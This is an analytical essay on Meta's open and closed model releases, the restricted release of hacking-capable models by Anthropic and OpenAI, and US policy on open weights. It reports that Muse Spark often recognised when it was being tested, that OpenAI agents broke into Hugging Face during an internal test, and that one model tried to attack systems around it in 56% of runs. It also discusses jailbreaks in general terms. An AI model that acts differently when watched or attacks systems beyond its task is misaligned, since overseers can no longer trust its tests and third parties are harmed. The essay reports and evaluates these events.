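For two years, developers who wanted to adapt an existing model's weights usually started with one of Meta's Llama models. After Llama 4 disappointed them in April 2025, Meta kept the weights of its next main model private. It resumed open releases in August 2026 but has kept its strongest models closed.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
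| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open weights, custom licence |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | Never released |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, custom licence with a revenue limit |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Closed |

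### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

Meta released Llama 4 less than three months after DeepSeek's R1 and adopted the same mixture-of-experts design. Scout had 109 billion parameters and Maverick had 400 billion. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a 2-trillion-parameter model intended mainly for distillation into smaller models. Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race*, thought Meta wanted to beat DeepSeek.

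Meta advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released placed far lower. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Meta denied this, and outsiders could not check without the training data. The LMArena complaint was better founded, because anyone could compare the two versions.

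The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

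### Closing Muse Spark

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter on "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety risks. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. A year earlier he had played down that commercial concern, saying that publishing one model would not give rivals a large advantage.

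By December CNBC was reporting that Meta's next model might be proprietary, according to Mint's *Meta could launch a new AI model early next year*. Meta launched it as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and withheld the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised new open-source models in the Muse family, but he gave no date.

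Wang explained the decision in a June interview. Muse Spark had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, and he said such risks were much harder to reduce in an open model than in a product Meta runs itself. He also admitted that the model was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models" (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’*, 2026).

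The safety reason for keeping a model closed is credible, since fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also describes another reason for caution. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning the model often recognised when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in use can look safer than it is, and if Meta discovers this after release, it can still correct a closed model.

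Meta also had commercial reasons to keep Muse Spark closed. It designed the model for its own assistant, with shopping features tied to Instagram and Facebook. It also planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on infrastructure in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

### The essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Meta had distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who had called Llama 2 only a step towards openness, approved of Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence but noted that Meta had published only the weights. Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, within weeks.

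Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

He argues that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values first, however carefully its developer trained it, and so could not serve everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies with their own AI systems check one another. Someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and government, and thinks the greatest danger is laboratories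 training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's. But in biology, one person who releases a pathogen can harm millions, and having the same AI model would not protect the victims. Zuckerberg acknowledges the risk but thinks governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge and should speed up the approval of treatments. If harmful cases emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that with its next model, but it could not withdraw weights people had already downloaded.

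He also expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because they can run the same models on more computers. But if so, power depends on computing capacity as well as access, and a person with a free assistant would still be much weaker than a company with data centres. Open weights do not change this, since most people could not afford to run a large model at full speed.

His argument also supports wide access more directly than it supports publishing weights. A cheap API would give people the superintelligent lawyer too. Open weights also guarantee that the supplier cannot later withdraw or change the model. This matters a great deal if the worry is concentrated power, but Zuckerberg says little about it in the essay.

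### Distillation and policy

Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had promised to act against Chinese companies that distil American models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasted his position with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation.

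The principle is reasonable for a customer who pays for answers and learns from them. It does not settle the dispute over the Chinese laboratories, because Anthropic also complained about thousands of fraudulent accounts. The principle also suits a company that is behind, which can learn more from its rivals' models than they can from its own. Meta dropped its ban on training other models with Llama's outputs in 2024, so Zuckerberg's view in 2026 is at least consistent with its more recent licences. The essay contains no promise to let competitors train on the outputs of Meta's closed models.

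He asked the American government for several other things:

- It should leave foreign open-source models available and reduce the restrictions on training data that he says put American developers at a disadvantage.
- It should avoid any policy that delays American releases, even by a month.
- It should continue export controls on chips and make it easier to build power plants and data centres.
- It should accept intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and engineers from the laboratories, so that it can repair critical systems before a model comes out.

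Looser data rules would help Meta directly, since authors have sued it for training on pirated books. The checkpoint proposal is more useful to the public, but its value depends on when the government receives the copy. A model can improve greatly after the main stage of training, as DeepSeek's did, so if the government tested only an earlier copy, it could badly underestimate what the final model can do.

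Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This is an improvement on April 2024, when he declined to say who would decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish. But he did not say whether the directors could stop a release, and he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

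### What critics replied

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a reply on Jeremy Daly's website, objected that Zuckerberg offers only two options, control by an elite or distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate high-risk uses, make companies liable for harm and fund public research. This is the best objection, because most of these measures would work for both open and closed models. Zuckerberg could answer that rules written for large companies tend to keep small ones out, but he would need to explain why liability or audits must have that effect.

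PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the letter uses "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions advertising, Meta's main business. The omission matters because Zuckerberg promises agents that serve each user's goals instead of the company's, and an advertising company would have an obvious reason to make its agents favour some products in their recommendations. His proposed private mode, in which Meta could not see a user's information, would reduce that conflict if Meta builds it.

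Others thought the essay was mainly for Meta's benefit. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described it as a defence against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices. That may be true, but the essay's argument about concentrated power could still be right.

### Muse Spark Open and the models above it

Meta published the promised large model on 15 October, 66 days after the essay. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion per token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes. The machines read 1.2 terabytes a second, so they could produce at most about 28 tokens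 a second if they took turns. That is fast enough for one person, but a company with many users would need a host.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the risks of open weights. It reported strong safeguards and said the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. In the announcement, Meta did not explain how it had dealt with the biological risks that Wang described in June, or say whether it had tested a deliberately retrained version, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It promised a full evaluation report later.

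The licence is free for many developers. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The limit applies to total revenue, so a cloud provider with $30 million in sales would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $100,000 from Muse Spark Open. A manufacturer of the same size could use the model internally without one.

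Moonshot AI had put a similar clause in Kimi K3's licence. Xu and Graham, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, called the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The new clause is designed to collect money from hosts, as Zuckerberg had long wanted, whereas Llama's old user limit affected only a few large rivals.

Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open rivalled the leading Chinese open models and sometimes beat them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. But Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, as The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* noted. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert also placed it behind the best Chinese open models, though he thought it had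 helped to halve the gap and judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

Three days earlier Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which Wang described to Bloomberg's Griffin as a "true frontier" model (*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, 2026). Meta sells Wonder through its API for $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It offers the stronger Wonder Full only to subscribers on two paid plans of its coding tool, according to Mynavi News' *Meta、新AIモデル「Muse Wonder」発表。長期記憶やPC操作にも対応* (2026). Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

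In November Meta added Muse Ember, a small model that it trained with Wonder Full. Ember costs a fortieth as much as Wonder, and Meta sells it for repetitive tasks within larger jobs, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). Lambert had hoped that open models would do this kind of work, but Ember is closed.

### The reasons of 2024 and 2026

The table compares the reasons in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter with those in the 2026 essay and the announcement of Muse Spark Open.

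| Reason | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can adapt a model and run it themselves | Yes | Kept |
| Open release prevents a few companies from holding too much power | Yes, briefly | Kept, and now the main argument |
| Wide access makes AI safer | Yes | Kept |
| The United States should lead in open models | Yes | Kept, with more concern about Chinese ones |
| Meta must not depend on a rival's platform, as it did on Apple's | Yes | Dropped |
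| Release does not reduce Meta's revenue | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside work on Llama will make it an industry standard | Yes | Mostly dropped |
| Models should be free to learn from one another's outputs | Only as a use of Llama | Added as a general principle |
| Independent directors should review releases | No | Added |

Zuckerberg mostly kept the public reasons and dropped the commercial ones. He could no longer say that Meta did not sell access to its models. Apple had also become a partner, and he thanked it for helping Muse Spark Open run well on its computers.

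### Principle, weakness or an opportunity

If principle were Meta's main motive, it would open its best models even when that hurt its business, and it has not. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", which is a good reason to keep Wonder closed. He can also say that selling Wonder to anyone who pays satisfies his principle of wide access. But if that principle is compatible with both open and closed release, it cannot explain why Meta moved from one to the other.

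Meta's weak competitive position, especially against other open models, better explains why it released open versions. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked Muse Spark 1.1 behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, neither of which had been available when Meta closed Muse Spark in April. Once customers could download two better models, Meta had little revenue to lose by opening one of its own, and doing so added less risk, although Meta did not make the argument about risk. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Muse Spark also trailed those rivals in April, so that weakness alone does not explain the change.

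American rivals had also left Meta an opportunity. OpenAI had not followed gpt-oss with a stronger general model, and Google was publishing only small ones. Officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models, so a large American alternative would appeal to companies worried about losing access. This opportunity best explains why Meta published a model as large as Muse Spark Open and did not stop at Glimmer. It is already shrinking, since the start-up Reflection announced its first open model, Beam, in the same week as Muse Spark Open, and Amazon published Ergo in December.

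Competition from Chinese open models and the lack of strong American ones explain Meta's return to open release better than principle does. Both conditions could change quickly, so the policy may change too.

Muse Wonder will be the clearest test of Meta's commitment to open release. Meta opened a version of Muse Spark about six months after launching the closed one, and at the same interval an open version of Wonder would arrive by about April 2027. The release would be stronger evidence of commitment if Wonder were still earning money from customers who could then switch to a free copy. Meta could also publish the safety criteria that its directors approve, and report any case in which they delayed a model. If it lets competitors train on Wonder's outputs, Meta will be acting on Zuckerberg's defence of distillation at some disadvantage to itself.

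## Restricted release and the safety case for closed weights

While Meta was returning to open release in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided that some abilities of their newest models were too dangerous to sell to everyone, even through an API, mainly because of the risk of hacking. These decisions are the most serious test so far of the safety argument for closed weights, because both companies published evidence of the danger and could widen or narrow access as they learned more.

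### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning that the software's makers did not yet know about them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, this skill came from the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software.

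Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. The project's eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. None received the weights. They sent requests through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these costs.

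By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare suppliers, and required each to meet its security standards. (TechSpot's count of 150 for April seems to be the number added in June.) Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

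Anthropic wanted the restriction to give defenders time to repair their software. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Fixing flaws was already slower than finding them. The first 50 or so partners had found about 200 flaws each on average, and if checking and fixing each flaw takes one engineer a day, one partner's flaws would take that engineer most of a working year.

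In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model generally. But later that month it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government soon forced both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline temporarily after receiving reports of a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic may have made quick progress on safeguards in June, or it may have accepted more risk than its post implied.

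Access to the restricted models has since become wider and cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the preview's, and security teams and life scientists can apply to use the model. By default, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to look for misuse. The same page reports that Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from the same month, scored 61.7%. So Anthropic was already selling the public a model with about as much hacking skill as one it was restricting, and relying on safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using that skill.

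### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a few testers.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something it should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first Critical model.

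Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used fewer tokens, and also found and used two zero-day flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that took over a hardened browser when the browser opened a web file, then ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI ran the V8 test with the looser safeguards it gives approved security staff, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results.

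The first testers were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Other defenders can apply to Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue adjusts the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models for harder tasks such as testing exploits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's advanced functions through Daybreak Blue after the first tests.

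In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, for selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test of remote attacks, Astra refused every task even with Blue's looser safeguards, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

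OpenAI also had a commercial interest in these announcements, since Forlini reports that the company regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. Its 2019 fear about GPT-2 had proved misplaced. But the evidence is better this time, because Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, classified all 81 flaws as high severity and began to fix them.

### What a provider can do after release

The safety argument for closed weights is that the provider keeps control it would lose by publishing them. It can give some customers more access than others, monitor requests for misuse, update everyone's safeguards at once and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

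These powers matter because refusal training is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On OpenAI's servers, however, separate classifiers examine those attempts, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Someone with the weights could try thousands of times unobserved, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

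Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the general argument for restricted release in a 2023 paper that called open versus closed a false dichotomy. They thought some models would soon be too dangerous to open, at least initially, because anyone could fine-tune them for harm and nobody could recall them. They also doubted that the lessons of open-source software would carry over, since flaws in models are harder to fix than flaws in code, and society cannot quickly fix its vulnerability to a new disease. They did not want every model closed, but they asked developers to assess the risks first and to consider other ways of getting the benefits of openness, such as staged release and special access for researchers.

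Z.ai publishes its model weights but accepts much of the safety case for keeping weights closed. In a framework co-written with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter risk limits for open models than for closed ones. They warn that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. But they point out that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-funded groups. Kimi K3, for example, would be hard for a lone criminal to retrain but not for a government.

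### The marginal-risk test

All this shows that a developer has less control over an open model, but not how much harm follows. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to find out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning the harm people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.
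3. Establish the existing defences, such as email filters against phishing.
4. Give evidence of how much harm the open model would add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found most of the studies incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. Researchers had often not compared the models with existing tools. For example, they might show that a model without safeguards would explain how to obtain a dangerous virus, but not check whether someone could learn as much from a search engine.

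The paper's main conclusion was that there was too little research to measure the added risk in most cases, although it is sometimes read as a defence of open models. The evidence was strongest for sexual images, because people were already using open image models to make fake nude pictures of real people and images of child abuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk for finding software flaws to be low at the time, because automated tools for this already existed and defenders could use the same models as attackers.

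That last judgement needs revisiting because GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for more than five times as many kernel flaws as a strong model from a few months earlier. Publishing its weights would therefore give attackers much more than existing tools do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit, which a criminal gang could afford if it had the model.

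The test can also miss cumulative risk when developers apply it to one release at a time. OpenAI's researchers noticed this when they tested gpt-oss, and Bengio and colleagues warn that individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one. If each new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 3%, and nobody considers 3% enough to stop a release, the number will be 34% higher after ten releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model added very little. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show the whole increase.

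Critics of open release also object to waiting for evidence of harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe, and that developers should open advanced models only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, ask for evidence that a release adds harm. The better rule depends on the worst plausible outcome. Waiting for evidence makes sense for spam, because people can respond after seeing some harm, but much less sense for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

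### Evidence of misuse, and safeguards that last

By 2026 there was more evidence of misuse, but most of it did not settle the comparison between open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations, but find little systematic data on how much harm this causes. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that attackers had used a DeepSeek model. This shows that open models are useful to attackers, but it is weak evidence of marginal risk, because the attackers might otherwise have used a closed model.

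Attackers also use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the organisations. Claude's safeguards failed to prevent the attacks, but monitoring let Anthropic stop them. DeepSeek could not do the same for a model running on an attacker's own machines.

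The most promising way to make open models safer is to remove dangerous material from their training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can make models ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than defences added later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text without losing unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering works best against people who do not already have that information. OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss made little difference, which suggests that filtering has to be thorough.

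Filtering training data is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A model can program well without knowing much about biological viruses, but Anthropic traced Mythos's hacking skill to its general understanding of software. Even if a developer left out guides to attacking computers, the model might still work out the attacks from what it knows about code. Moonshot AI and Tencent face this problem in trying to weaken only their models' offensive skills.

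### Where closed weights did not protect people

Keeping weights private protects the public only if nobody steals them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and companies lack the secret intelligence about threats that governments have. A thief would get the model without the filters and monitoring on the provider's servers, and the public might never learn of the theft. Publishing a model at least makes it available to defenders too.

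Closed weights also do not prevent a developer's own model from causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. It has since deactivated the unreleased model, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI then built a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

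The same incident produced the best-known argument for open weights as a defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents were responsible, confirms the main facts. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using leading closed models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the records from leaving its systems.

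Hugging Face did not name the closed models, but the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The company advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview with Forlini, saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He had an interest in this conclusion because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his staff had run into the problem during a real attack.

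Providers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, which is the purpose of Daybreak and Anthropic's verification programme. That would not help a company that had not applied before it was attacked. Some security researchers also say Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Customers of any hosted model must also send their evidence to another company. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's API, it would have sent the records to the company whose agents had attacked it.

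### Which dangers each argument fits

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* This is true of the risk that a developer loses control of its model, but not of every risk, as the table shows.

| Danger | Do closed weights help? | Why |
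|---|---|---|
| A novice seeks help with a biological weapon | Yes, more than in any other case | One success could harm millions, and defenders gain little from having the same model |
| Attackers look for unknown flaws in important software | Yes, for a limited time | Defenders can repair the flaws first |
| Criminals write phishing messages | Very little | Weaker models and older tools are good enough |
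| People make fake sexual images | Little for new models | Capable open image models are already public |
| A hostile state wants the model | Only if the provider's security holds | A stolen copy has none of the provider's controls |
| A developer's own agents attack someone | No | The developer already has the weights |
| The victim of an attack needs help quickly | No, open weights work better | The victim can use the model without approval or sharing evidence |

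For biology, closed weights are the safer choice once a model could give a novice substantial help, unless filtering proves reliable in much larger models than those tested so far. Keeping the weights closed lets a provider correct its mistakes. Open release remains reasonable for models well below that level, where the benefits to researchers and users are large and the added risk is small.

Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Withholding a model like Mythos makes sense while it is far ahead of what attackers have, if defenders use the time to repair their software. The argument for withholding it weakens as rivals catch up, because attackers will then have other models and the restriction will mostly slow down defenders without special access. In June, Anthropic estimated that many comparable models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027.

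## The dispute in Washington over open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI could limit who used their models, but nobody in the United States could withdraw a model that a Chinese company had published. This changed the policy debate. In 2023, officials in Washington were asking whether American companies such as Meta should be free to publish powerful models. By the summer of 2026, they were asking whether American companies should be free to use Chinese models, and how to persuade more American developers to publish their own.

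### Policy from 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to notify the government and share their safety test results, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

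Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness the next day, just before governments met for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, acknowledged that people could abuse open models but said they could abuse closed ones too. They rejected the idea that only tight company control could protect against large-scale harm, and argued that openness allowed independent research, public scrutiny and competition.

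In 2024 the dispute moved to California, where a bill called SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and legislators limited that duty to copies the developer controlled. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

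Staff of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI* that the bill would have made open developers monitor and control what others did with their models. This overstates the final text, although a developer could still have been liable for carelessly publishing a model that someone then modified to cause a catastrophe. The staff also blamed such proposals for China's lead in open models. That explanation is hard to believe, because none of the proposed restrictions took effect and Meta published Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 while legislators were discussing them.

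In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, delivered the study Biden had ordered. It advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it wanted officials to track marginal risk so that they could act if the danger grew.

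Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration wrote that open models helped start-ups, researchers and organisations that have sensitive data, and that American ones could become global standards. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for 30 days of government testing before release. The administration had reportedly planned on 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

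Ten days later the Commerce Department barred everyone except American nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign organisations using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

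The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. Customers abroad learned that the American government could cut them off from a closed model without warning, which made open weights more attractive to them. But the order also showed why some officials prefer closed models, since the government could not have cut off access if Anthropic had published the weights.

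### Kimi K3 and the idea of a ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Reports soon followed that some American officials wanted to ban companies from using Chinese open models. In public, officials complained mostly about copying. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, treated distillation by Chinese companies as theft of intellectual property. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the administration had not yet set detailed standards for either, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

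The administration had considered milder measures before. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a 2025 proposal to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with foreign organisations. Listing a developer would probably not be enough to stop people using its models, since Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used the Z.ai model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

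Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese brands grew elsewhere. The comparison holds for the global market, since developers in other countries would keep using K3 and Qwen. It is weaker on security, because American officials could reasonably want Chinese models out of government systems even if the rest of the world used them.

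### The letter of 24 July

Companies that favoured open weights responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter and reports 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon.

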